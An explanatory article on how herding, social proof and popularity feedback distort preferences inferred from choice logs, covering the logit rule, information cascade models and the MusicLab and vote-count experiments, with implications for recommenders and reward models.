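# Herding and Popularity Feedback in Choice Data: How They Distort Learned Preferences and What Can Be Done

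## What choice data record and what a learner infers from them

Choice data are records of what people picked, clicked, bought, rated or voted for. A learner is any person or system that estimates preferences from these records, such as an economist who fits a demand model, a music service's recommender, or the reward model that scores a language model's answers during training. The working assumption is that people choose what they like. Herding, which means choosing an option partly because others chose it, weakens this assumption. One cause of herding is social proof, or treating other people's choices as evidence that an option is good. Platforms also often give the most exposure to options that people have already chosen most. This creates a popularity feedback loop, in which past choices raise an option's exposure or appeal and so produce more choices of it. A song that got lucky in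 its first week can then appear in the records to have broad appeal.

### From exposure to log entry

Suppose a woman opens a film service with thousands of films in its catalogue. The service shows her forty of them, which gives those forty exposure, meaning that she can now choose them. She scrolls quickly and pays attention to perhaps ten. Some carry a popularity cue, which is a visible sign of other people's choices, such as a view count, an average rating or a "Top 10" badge. She picks one, watches it and gives it four stars. The service logs one line with her user number, the film, the time and the word "played", and another with the same details and a 4. Neither line records which other films were on her screen, which ones she paid attention to, or which popularity cues she saw.

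Even when a service records what it recommends, those records show little about what people noticed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 17,512 clicks. The app recorded the lists it generated for a user on a given day, but not whether a list ever appeared on screen. Among the clicks that Park could compare with that day's list, only 11.29% were on an article in the list, against 9.13% for a date-matched baseline. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headline modules, category tabs, search and notifications.

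A choice is weaker evidence of liking than it looks. A click in Park's data shows that someone opened an article, but not whether they read it. Jung and An (2026) point out in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* that readers may dislike click-bait and still click it. People also buy products before they use them, and Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) note in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that many one-star and two-star reviews come from confirmed purchasers. A rating given after the film has ended is better informed, but by then the woman has also seen the average rating on the page and may have it in mind when she picks her own.

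Logs usually omit the options that the person passed over or never saw. Public datasets like Amazon's contain only the items that users interacted with. *LoopMemGR* (2026), a paper on recommenders with a memory of past exposure, had to generate the missing exposure records by running a simulated recommender over each user's history. Without such records, a missing click could mean that the item did not suit the user or, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) stress in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, that the user never knew about it.

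Some datasets also record what users were shown. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2023) identifies four public datasets that link each choice to its impression, the set of items on the user's screen at the time. Ten more contain impressions and choices but don't link them, so researchers can't tell which other items were on screen when a user made a choice. Jung and An use an archive of headline tests from the news site Upworthy that records how many times the site showed each headline and how many clicks it received, so a click rate can be computed. For one article, one headline drew clicks from 1.20% of impressions and another from 0.27%. The site assigned headlines at random, so better placement is unlikely to explain the difference.

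The popularity cue shown at the moment of choice is even harder to find. *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), a dataset from a streaming service, includes even the lists that drew no response, and describes each list by an identifier, its position on the screen, its length and the ordered items. None of those fields would record a view count shown on the screen. An analyst could try to reconstruct the count from everyone's earlier choices, but that requires a complete log with timestamps, and one of the four connected datasets, from the online marketplace FINN.no, has no timestamps. An unlogged view count is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, which is information that affects a person's assessment of the options but never reaches the model that learns from that assessment.

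### The logit rule

To get from choices to preferences a learner needs a rule that connects them. The usual one gives each option a utility, a number for how much people like it, and supposes that on each occasion a random amount, standing for mood and everything else unobserved, adds to or subtracts from that number. People pick whichever option comes out highest. With a standard assumption about the shape of the randomness, this yields the logit rule, which for two options goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model:

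P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B.

Stanford's *Glossary*, part of the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, states the rule relating utility to choice. If A and B have equal utility, each gets half the choices. A gets 73% of the choices if its utility is 1 higher than B's, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. With more than two options, each option's share is proportional to e raised to its utility.

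The learner applies the rule in reverse. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, it estimates the utility gap as the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. With many options and many comparisons, it searches for the set of utilities that makes all the recorded choices together most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the search as driven by surprise. If the current estimates give A a 73% chance and A is chosen, the estimates move in proportion to 0.27; if A is not chosen, they move the other way in proportion to 0.73. The choices determine only the gaps between utilities, since adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction.

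The same arithmetic underlies Elo chess ratings and direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the model's current theory and includes such uses.

The learner's most important assumption for herding is that choices are independent once the options and their utilities are given. Only then can it validly compute the probability of the whole dataset by multiplying the probabilities of the single choices. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes this assumption in its definition of the model. People who copy others' choices violate it. If 100 people choose between two songs separately and the true share for A is 73%, the observed share will typically miss by about 4 percentage points. If instead ten people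 choose for themselves and nine followers copy each of them, the log still has 100 lines but contains only ten judgements, and the typical miss grows to 14 points. The learner still reports 4 because it treats the 100 choices as independent. The extreme case is an information cascade, a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores their own information and follows earlier choosers.

### Selection bias and influence distortion

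Copying is one way the inference can fail. More generally, a learner can infer the wrong preferences because it has the wrong sample of responses or because the responses themselves have changed.

Selection bias is error that arises when the observed responses come from an unrepresentative set of people or options. Adomavicius and colleagues give the example of a film recommender whose only ratings come from teenagers, and only about horror films. Even if every rating is sincere, the ratings are a poor guide to what the teenagers' grandparents would enjoy or what the teenagers think of comedies. Milder selection bias is common because people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that collected users' ratings of randomly selected items and compared them with ratings of items the users had picked. People tended to pick and rate what they liked, and they were more likely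 to rate particularly good or particularly bad items.

Influence distortion is error that arises because a popularity cue changed the response itself. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) reports that a beer with a very high first rating gets a second rating half a standard deviation higher, on average, than the same beer gets after a very low first rating. The second drinker tried and rated the beer, so the sample is sound, but the rating differs from what it would have been without that influence. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, moving a displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale moved users' own ratings by about 0.35 stars, even for items they had just watched or heard. Those predictions were mostly personalised, but in a study with jokes, displaying other users' average rating had an effect of similar size.

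Under the logit rule, a learner cannot tell from choices alone how much of a song's utility comes from the song and how much from its displayed popularity. Suppose people like two songs equally, but a large play count beside song A raises its utility by 1 for everyone who sees it. Song A then gets 73% of their choices. A learner without the play count infers a utility gap of 1 and attributes it to the song itself.

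Unrepresentative samples and distorted responses need different remedies. Propensity weighting, which gives more weight to responses that had little chance of entering the data, can correct an unrepresentative sample, but it assumes that each recorded response is true. A single feature of the page can cause both errors. Chen and colleagues observe that items at the top of a list get more attention and also more trust. A bestseller badge plausibly works the same way, drawing attention from people who would have scrolled past and persuading some of those who look.

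A lopsided distribution of choices does not prove herding or popularity feedback, because good options become popular too. If nine of ten songs have the same utility, the tenth has a utility 2 higher, and everyone hears all ten and chooses alone, the logit rule gives the better song 45% of the choices and each of the others about 6%. It is also weak evidence of herding that products with high early ratings go on to receive high later ones. As *When Sheep Shop* warns, a good beer would produce that pattern without any herding. Identifying herding requires knowing what the later ratings would have been if the early ones had been different, which an ordinary log does not record.

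### Which preference to estimate

Choice data can be called distorted only relative to some true preference. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, define the true preference for an item as independent preference, the percentage of users who like it when they know nothing of anyone else's preferences. Adomavicius and colleagues apply a similar standard to ratings. They say retailers, system designers and users all expect a rating to reflect the person's experience of the item, unaffected by the recommendation that led to it.

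Independent preferences are arguably not the only real ones. Someone buying a washing machine cannot test how it will run in its eighth year, but other buyers know things that she does not. The choice she makes after reading their reviews may well serve her better than the one she would have made alone, and it is just as much hers. Such choices can still be poor evidence about the machine when a learner adds them up. If the thousandth buyer relied on the first fifty, her purchase partly repeats their judgement, and a learner that treats it as new evidence counts that judgement again.

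Messaging apps are different because they become more valuable as more people use them. An app that none of her friends have is nearly useless to her, however well designed it is. She could still say which app she would prefer if she didn't know what others used, but her answer would be about layout and features, and would predict little about what she installs. The number of other users is part of what she wants in a messaging app, so removing its effect from the data would remove part of her preference.

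The right target therefore depends on how the estimate will be used, and the same dataset can suit one use and mislead another. A radio station deciding which unknown bands to promote needs to estimate independent preference, because the station will supply the visibility itself. A warehouse manager forecasting next month's sales for a site that will keep displaying bestseller badges needs to predict choices as they will actually occur, including the effect of popularity, so correcting for that influence would make the forecast worse. A regulator asking whether people could leave a dominant messaging app needs separate estimates of the value of the app's design and the value of each additional user. For a reward model, the target is normally each annotator's own view of the answers, since agreement among annotators is much weaker evidence if they reached it by looking at one another's votes.

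### Unbiased and consistent estimators

An estimator can be judged by whether it is unbiased and whether it is consistent. The estimates from an unbiased estimator average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole process, each with new early choosers. A consistent estimator converges to the true value within a single history as data accumulate. Knyazev and Oosterhuis show that an estimator can have either property without the other.

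In a simple example of herding, 60% of viewers would like a film if they judged alone, but only the first viewer rates it independently and everyone afterwards copies that rating. This is the limiting case of the linear herding model, in which each response mixes independent preference with the average of past responses. The film would end with all thumbs up in 60% of reruns and none in the other 40%. The share of thumbs up is therefore an unbiased estimator, because its average over reruns is 60%. But it is not consistent, because in any one history it stays at 0% or 100% however many ratings follow.

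An estimator can also be biased but consistent. Suppose viewers judge independently, the true share of thumbs up is 60%, and an analyst adds one imaginary thumbs up and one imaginary thumbs down before computing the share. After three ratings the estimate averages 56%, but after a thousand it is only 0.02 of a percentage point too low. For most purposes, this estimator is more useful than one that is unbiased but inconsistent, because a platform has only one history and can't average over reruns. However, consistency doesn't guarantee that the estimate improves quickly, and Knyazev and Oosterhuis caution that getting close to the truth may take more data than anyone can collect.

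## How following others concentrates choice

Suppose a log shows 900 downloads of one app and 100 of another. The 900 people may have taken the majority's choice as a sign of quality, wanted to fit in, looked only at the bestseller list, or needed the app their friends use. The log looks the same in every case, but how much we can learn from it about independent preference varies greatly. We can learn very little when people copy because they think others know better. In the standard model of such copying, three or four choices typically carry all the log's information about quality, however long the log grows.

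### The cascade model

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, built this model to explain why whole populations settle on one behaviour and then suddenly drop it. For example, two washing machines, A and B, go on sale, and each is equally likely to be the more reliable one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and all have the same preference for the more reliable machine. Each buyer has a private signal, such as a remark from a repairer, that points to the better machine 70% of the time. She sees all earlier purchases but not the signals behind them.

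The model also needs a rule for a buyer whose evidence is evenly balanced. The 1992 paper has her toss a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory since then, has her follow her own signal, which simplifies the arithmetic.

The first buyer follows her signal, so her purchase reveals it. Suppose she buys A. If the second buyer's signal also favours A, he buys A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel, and under the survey's rule he buys B. His purchase therefore reveals his signal too.

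If the first two buyers choose different machines, the third learns nothing from their purchases and is in the same position as the first. If both bought A, she knows of two signals for A. Suppose her own signal favours B. The probability of these three signals is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if A is the better machine and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if B is. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.147/0.210, or 70%, and she buys A against her own signal. She would also have bought A if her signal had favoured it, so later buyers learn nothing about her signal from her purchase. The fourth buyer realises this, so he has the same evidence from earlier purchases as she had and also buys A whatever his own signal, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and under these assumptions one begins as soon as either machine leads by two purchases.

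We can calculate the chance of a wrong cascade by taking buyers in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability 0.49 and wrong signals with probability 0.09. They disagree with probability 0.42, in which case the process starts again. The process ends with the first pair that agrees, so the cascade favours the worse machine with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. If each signal is correct with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

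Each pair has a 58% chance of starting a cascade, so a cascade takes an average of 1/0.58 = 1.72 pairs, or about 3.4 purchases, to start. Only the purchases up to that point carry private information. After ten purchases, the chance that no cascade has started is 1.3%. Even if the log records 10,000 sales, using it to pick the better machine is only about as reliable as a majority vote among five people who decided alone, which would be right 84% of the time.

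A learner that treats the purchases as independent will also badly misjudge the difference in utility between the machines. If a thousand buyers had judged alone, about 70% would have chosen the better machine, which implies a utility gap of 0.85 under the logit rule. A cascade can easily produce 999 purchases of one machine and 1 of the other, which implies a gap of 6.9, possibly in favour of the worse machine.

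### Early luck and the order of choices

The outcome depends on who arrives first. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone buys A if the first four signals are A, A, B, B, but everyone buys B if the same signals arrive in the order B, B, A, A. According to the survey's first version, the popularity rankings of songs in the MusicLab experiments were also only weakly correlated across separately run markets.

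More information is wasted when signals are weak. If each signal is right 51% of the time, the cascade is right only 52% of the time, even though pooling thousands of such signals would almost certainly identify the better machine. Breaking ties with a coin toss, as in the 1992 paper, also raises the chance of a wrong cascade, from 16% to about 25% when signals are 70% accurate, because the second buyer sometimes discards a signal that contradicts the first purchase.

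A better-informed first buyer can make later choices worse. Suppose everyone knows that her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Every later buyer then copies her, even when their own signal disagrees, because hers is more reliable. The whole market depends on one signal and is right 71% of the time, compared with 84% when all buyers are equally well informed. An expert whose review appears before anyone else has chosen could have this effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority so that the junior judges couldn't follow the senior ones.

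Another 1992 model, by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, leads to the same kind of error. As the survey describes it, people choose a point between 0 and 1, and only one point earns a reward. Some people have no signal, and the others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they can't tell which. Choosing a point near the right one earns nothing, so a person whose own signal is slightly different has no reason to adjust an earlier person's choice a little. She either copies it exactly or chooses a different point, and the crowd can settle on a wrong one.

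A continuous choice can prevent cascades if smaller errors bring smaller losses. A person who has to state a number will then adjust it for every difference in her evidence, so others can work out her signal. Purchases are much coarser, and adding just one more option may not help. In an example in the survey's first version, Bikhchandani and colleagues let people whose signals are right 70% of the time rate a product 0, ½ or 1, where the truth is 0 or 1 and the loss is the squared error. Choosing the extreme that the signal favors gives an average loss of 0.3, while choosing ½ gives a certain loss of 0.25. The first person therefore chooses ½ whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her. With five evenly spaced ratings, the long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

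### What breaks a cascade

A cascade may rest on a net lead of only two signals, even after millions of people have joined it. Suppose a consumer magazine publishes a test that favours B and is as reliable as one buyer's signal. The net evidence for A falls from two signals to one, so a buyer whose own signal favours B is now undecided and follows that signal, which makes purchases informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of such announcements in the 1992 paper, using signals that are right 75% of the time and the coin-toss rule. Without announcements, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one announcement per thousand people raised this to 0.86, and ten raised it to 0.98.

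Very strong private signals can also end a wrong cascade. With 70% signals, no buyer is ever sure enough to go against a lead of two. Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied what happens when signals vary in strength. They call signals unbounded if private evidence can make some people arbitrarily close to certain, in either direction. The survey reports that, with two actions and two possible states of the world, the crowd is sure to reach the correct choice eventually if signals are unbounded, but can stay wrong forever if their strength is limited.

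This result is weak reassurance for anyone with a real dataset. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no data can show whether very strong signals are extremely rare or don't exist. Learning can be so slow that it appears to have stopped. The result also assumes that private information is free. If it has even a small cost that is the same for everyone, people eventually stop acquiring it and learning stops, even when some of the available signals are very strong.

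Visible outcomes help correct mistakes about options that people try. If neighbours can see that machine B keeps breaking down, a wrong cascade on B won't last. The 1992 paper cites a possible case from a New Mexico village with 84 growers. A hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

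People can't learn from outcomes how good an option is if nobody tries it. In an example that Bikhchandani and colleagues take from Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011), one action pays either 1 or −1 and another pays either 2 or −2. If the first pays 1 and early opinion of the second is unfavourable, everyone may keep choosing the first and never discover that the second pays 2. More accurate reviews can even increase the chance of a wrong cascade, since a reliable good review of one product discourages people from trying its rival. Individuals have little incentive to try unexplored options for the benefit of strangers.

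People who can't see earlier choices also add fresh information, because they have to use their own signals. Very few of them may be enough for later choosers to learn which option is right. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2011) that the survey describes, the nth person sees no earlier choices with probability 1/n and sees all of them otherwise. On average, only about seven of the first thousand people and fourteen of the first million see no earlier choices. The probability that a new chooser is right still approaches 100% as the sequence continues, because such people keep arriving and everyone else can learn from them.

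Showing people only part of the information about earlier choices doesn't reliably prevent herding. A download counter, for example, shows how many people took an app but not how many looked at it and declined. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) studied this case with choosers who also don't know how many people came before them. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that only a cascade towards adoption is then possible, and that in a large population one is almost certain to occur whether or not the product is good. If people have some idea of how many came before them, a low count suggests that many declined, so a cascade of rejection also becomes possible.

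All this assumes that people realise how much copying has gone on before them, and many don't. They may treat a hundred purchases as a hundred independent opinions, as a naive learner does. In the models of this error that the survey reviews, the crowd can become increasingly confident in a wrong answer. These cascades are much harder to break than those in the 1992 model, where everyone knows that the lead rests on little evidence. An option can therefore stay popular for a long time without being good.

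### Differing tastes

The washing-machine buyers all want the same thing. A buyer of music or novels knows that earlier buyers may want something different from what she wants, so their choices are weaker evidence about what she would like.

Suppose two earlier listeners, each judging alone, chose album A. As before, each had a 70% chance of picking the album that suited them better. But each has only a 75% chance of sharing our listener's taste, and otherwise prefers the opposite album. Each therefore had a 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% chance of choosing the album that suits her better. If her own signal, which is right 70% of the time, favours B, the odds that A suits her better are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96 to 1, so she narrowly prefers B. If the earlier listeners were certain to share her taste, she would be 70% sure of A. It would take three listeners with a 75% chance of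 sharing her taste to change her mind, and if that chance were only 50%, no number of them would be enough.

Known differences in taste therefore keep more choices informative. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a model of online reviews by Ifrach and colleagues (2019) in which customers differ so much that a purchase and a refusal are both always possible, whatever the crowd believes. As a result, the crowd eventually learns the product's quality.

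Strong tastes can also make people ignore their information about quality. The survey describes models of asset markets in which some traders value an asset for reasons of their own, such as the control that comes with owning shares. Traders who value it highly enough buy, and those who value it little enough sell, whatever their private signals. Their trades therefore add no information about the asset's common value, but they are good evidence of what each trader personally wants. A log of these trades is much more useful for learning preferences than one from the washing-machine shop.

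### Conformity

A buyer in a cascade is herding rationally, because she wants the better machine and treats other people's choices as evidence about it. A conformist wants to match other people for its own sake or to avoid the consequences of standing out. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast both kinds of conformity with cascades in the 1992 paper. Pressure to conform gets stronger as more people join, and small shocks don't break it. A cascade need not get stronger as it grows, so a little new information may end it.

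Conformity can make people appear to prefer the option they like less. Suppose a pupil prefers plain trainers to a popular brand by 1 unit of utility, but matching her classmates, who wear the brand, is worth 2 units to her. Under the logit rule, she would choose the brand 73% of the time, compared with 27% if matching didn't matter to her. A model fitted only to her shoe choices would estimate that she prefers the brand by 1 unit. However, her choice of the brand shows only that any dislike of it is probably smaller than the value she places on fitting in.

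The pupils who wear plain trainers anyway reveal more about their preferences, since they probably dislike the brand enough to resist the pressure. In a cascade, too, someone who goes against a crowd of buyers is likely to have unusually good information. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people who see only the totals for each option sometimes do best to follow the minority.

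Privacy affects the two kinds of herding differently. If the pupil's classmates will never see her choice, she has no reason to fear their disapproval, although she may still enjoy matching them. A washing-machine buyer who orders in secret has just as much reason to copy, because she can still see what others bought. An anonymous vote that displays a running total therefore protects voters from social pressure, but they can still treat the total as evidence.

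### Limited attention

People often follow others to save effort, for example by buying the most popular washing machine instead of spending an evening reading the specifications of forty. The survey models this effort as a price for the private signal. Suppose each buyer can pay a small fee for a signal that is right 70% of the time. The first buyer pays and follows it. The second gains nothing by paying, because her own signal could at most offset the first purchase and leave her undecided. She copies the first buyer, and so does everyone after her. The log then contains one informative choice instead of 3.4, and the choice they all make is right 70% of the time.

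Popularity can also determine which options people consider, without affecting how they judge them. Suppose a service has fifty equally good films. Half its viewers consider all fifty, and the other half look only at a chart of ten. Each film on the chart gets 6% of the choices, and each of the others gets 1%. A model fitted on the assumption that every viewer considered all fifty films will give the charted films a utility advantage of 1.8. This error comes only from unequal exposure, since every viewer chose sincerely among the films they considered. Comparisons between films on the chart are as reliable as if no chart existed. If a ranking algorithm then updates the chart from these choices, the ten films will tend to stay on it.

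### Benefits of using what others use

Some products are more useful when other people choose them too. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of the Betamax video system. They consider it a better technology than its rival, but it disappeared because the rival had this advantage. Drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else for a similar reason, and few of them prefer left or right for its own sake.

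When people benefit from choosing what others choose, their choices can hide a shared preference for the alternative. Suppose six friends use messaging app B. Each values B's design at 2 and app A's design at 4, and gains 1 for every friend on the same app. Staying with B is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to each of them, while moving to A alone is worth 4. If all six moved, each would get 4 + 5 = 9. Each is right to stay on B while the others do, so a learner can't tell from their choices that they would all be better off on A. To separate the value of an app's design from the value of having friends on it, the learner needs cases in which the number of friends on each app varies for reasons unrelated to design.

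### The chooser's gain and the learner's loss

Following others for information is usually good for the person who does it. If a thousand people bought washing machines without seeing one another's purchases, about 700 would get the better one. If they could see earlier purchases, the average would rise to about 844. Nearly everyone gets the better machine in 84% of the possible sequences of purchases, and nearly everyone gets the worse one in the other 16%. A buyer who doesn't yet know which will happen should still prefer to see what others have bought.

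The thousand separate decisions would give a learner better evidence. If it picked the machine with more sales, it would choose wrongly less than once in 10,000 reruns, compared with about 16% of the time when the buyers could see one another. Copying therefore leaves the learner much worse informed, even though it makes the average buyer better informed. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this as an information externality, meaning that people choose what is best for themselves and ignore their choice's value as evidence for others.

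Later buyers bear part of that loss, so their interests partly match the learner's. The 1992 paper suggests that it may be better to hide the first group's choices until the whole group has chosen. Suppose the shop hides the first 21 purchases from those 21 buyers and then shows them to everyone else. A majority of 21 independent buyers is right 97% of the time, so on average about 968 of the thousand buyers get the better machine, more than if every buyer saw all earlier purchases or none did. The first 21 are worse off as a group, since each has only a 70% chance of being right and most would have done better by looking at earlier purchases.

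Following others can make even the chooser less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which private signals have a small cost and people see earlier choices imperfectly. Everyone after the first person avoids the cost by copying a choice they may have misread, so they are right less often than if they had each obtained their own signal. They are still better off, because the saving outweighs the loss of accuracy.

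## What experiments with visible popularity have found

A market runs only once, so nobody can see how a hit song would have done if other people had heard it first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by running the same small market several times. Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers and young adults. Visitors picked a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

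The site assigned a random fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The independent group's downloads therefore measure preferences unaffected by other visitors' choices, while differences between the worlds show how much the songs' downloads depended on chance and on who arrived first.

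Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded for visitors to the eight worlds and randomly ordered for the independent group.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and there are S songs,

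G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S).

This is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song takes everything. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. For the independent group, they compared random halves of the group instead. The values below come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

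| | Independent group | Worlds with download counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, random grid | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42, mean 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient, ranked column | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56, mean 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, random grid | 0.5 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Unpredictability, ranked column | 0.4 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%. Two songs picked at random from a ranked world differed in share by about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points in the independent group. The same song's share differed by 1.3 points between one ranked world and another, which is more than half the average share. Some of that difference is chance, since a song's share also differed by 0.4 points between random halves of the independent group.

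More data would remove the differences between worlds that come from ordinary chance, but perhaps not those that come from visible download counts. Krumme and colleagues simulated the ranked market for 100,000 listens instead of the usual 2,500. The difference between worlds fell to 0.005 points without download counts, but was still 0.8 points with them. When counts are visible, a song's share of downloads in a single world therefore behaves much like an inconsistent estimator of how much people like the song.

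Songs that the independent group liked did better on average in the other worlds. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares also varied most from world to world. Salganik and Watts found that predicting the shares in a ranked world from those in the independent group gave an error only 16% smaller than assuming that all songs would do equally well.

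Averaging over several worlds cancelled out much of the luck. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds in each experiment, and the averages from the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Researchers can't do this with a log from one real market, because it covers only one world.

Salganik and Watts also repeated the ranked experiment with 2,930 people from a different source, who were older and more international. Inequality was about as high as before, but unpredictability seemed lower. These visitors listened to an average of 7.2 songs in the worlds with counts, compared with 3.5 in the earlier ranked experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. In both original experiments, the median visitor played one song and downloaded none.

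The rise in inequality also occurs outside music. *An experimental study of the generation of inequality and unpredictability* found that, in a similar market for academic papers, showing accurate download counts concentrated downloads on fewer papers.

### Trying a song and keeping it

Visitors to MusicLab first chose which song to play, and after hearing it decided whether to download it. Download counts clearly affected the first decision. In the random grid, visitors who saw counts had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the ranked column, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

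Krumme and colleagues concluded from the MusicLab data that the counts affected only which songs people played, not whether they then downloaded them. If so, a learner could avoid the distortion by using the share of listeners who download each song. Suppose visitors play song A 500 times and download it 200 times, while they play song B 50 times and download it 25 times. A has eight times as many downloads, but only 40% of its listeners download it, compared with 50% of B's.

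Their evidence for the claim is weaker than it first appears. Across the 48 songs, the appeal of a song's title, measured by how often people clicked on it, was almost unrelated to how often listeners then downloaded the song (R² = 0.012). An attractive title was therefore a poor guide to whether visitors would like the song. But the independent group, which produced these data, saw no counts, so the data can't show how counts affect judgement.

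The simulation is more relevant. In it, the counts change only which songs people play, and each song has a fixed chance of being downloaded once played. Its ranked worlds had a mean Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, close to MusicLab's 0.51 and 1.3. An effect on which songs people play is therefore enough by itself to produce roughly the inequality and unpredictability of the real experiment. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect on downloading, particularly since Krumme and colleagues chose the strength of influence that best fitted these same results.

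In the published totals, visitors to the random grid downloaded 29.3% of the songs they played when counts were hidden and 30.2% when they were shown. In the ranked column, the shares were 38.8% and 40.1%. These differences are tiny compared with the effect on what people played. In the later experiment with older visitors, however, the share rose from 14.3% to 19.3%, an increase of about a third.

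The counts may have caused that increase by leading people to songs they liked better, or by making them like the same songs more. If high counts encouraged downloads and low counts discouraged them, the two effects could also offset each other in an overall average. The best test would compare how often people who played a song downloaded it in worlds where it happened to have a high count and in worlds where it had a low one. On the existing evidence, counts in MusicLab mainly changed what people tried, but probably also had some effect on what they kept.

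Using download rates also requires a record of listens, which MusicLab kept but many sales logs lack. Rates for unpopular songs are noisy, too. With only 50 listens, song B's rate of 50% would typically be off by about 7 points, so its lead over A could easily be luck. And the people who chose to play B may have had unusual tastes.

### Vote counts, position and quality

Download rates are also less useful if a popularity cue changes people's opinion of something they have already examined. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) found that it can. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look through 100 science stories and vote for the ones they would recommend. Workers saw each story's title and summary and could click to read the whole story. Some also saw its vote count.

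Workers voted for 66% of the stories they clicked on when they could see vote counts, compared with 50% when they couldn't. Workers who saw counts also clicked on fewer stories, so they may have been choosing better ones. Hogg and Lerman therefore compared the same stories with and without counts and found that most were more likely to receive a vote after a click when counts were visible. That likelihood averaged 65% for stories with counts below the median and 75% for those above it.

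The difference in tasks may explain why this effect was larger than the one in MusicLab's first two experiments. People deciding whether to keep a song only have to know whether they like it. Hogg and Lerman asked workers which stories reported important scientific topics, and other people's votes are some evidence of a topic's importance. A reward model's annotators face a similar question when they judge which of two answers is more accurate.

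Hogg and Lerman also compared the effect of counts with that of a story's quality and position. They first showed the stories without counts and in random order, and used the votes to fit a simple model:

P(vote) = appeal of the story × visibility of its position.

Appeal is the chance that someone votes for a story after seeing its title and summary, and visibility is the chance that they see it. A story at the top of the list was about five times as visible as one in the middle. Hogg and Lerman used appeal and visibility to predict the number of votes, then compared that prediction with the votes workers actually cast when they could later see vote counts.

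Relative to that prediction, stories in the top quarter of the range of vote counts received about twice as many votes as stories in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was 3 for appeal and 4 for position. Hogg and Lerman conclude that visible counts accounted for about half as much variation in votes as content and position did.

This estimate is rough, because only 165 of the 81,300 occasions on which a worker could have seen a story with its count involved a count in the top quarter of the range. The true effect of the counts may also be somewhat less than a factor of two, because the counts were real and so depended partly on quality. If the model underestimates how good a story is, that story will collect a high count and also get more votes than the model predicts, even if nobody looks at the count. Hogg and Lerman's method pulled the appeal estimates closer together to reduce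 noise, which makes the model more likely to underestimate the best stories.

Because position matters, the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.19 to 0.51 in MusicLab's ranked worlds can't be attributed to social proof alone. Those worlds showed counts and also gave popular songs better placement. Hogg and Lerman say their earlier work showed that ordering by itself could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had put down to social influence. In the random grid, which gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of counts, the coefficient rose only from 0.24 to 0.35.

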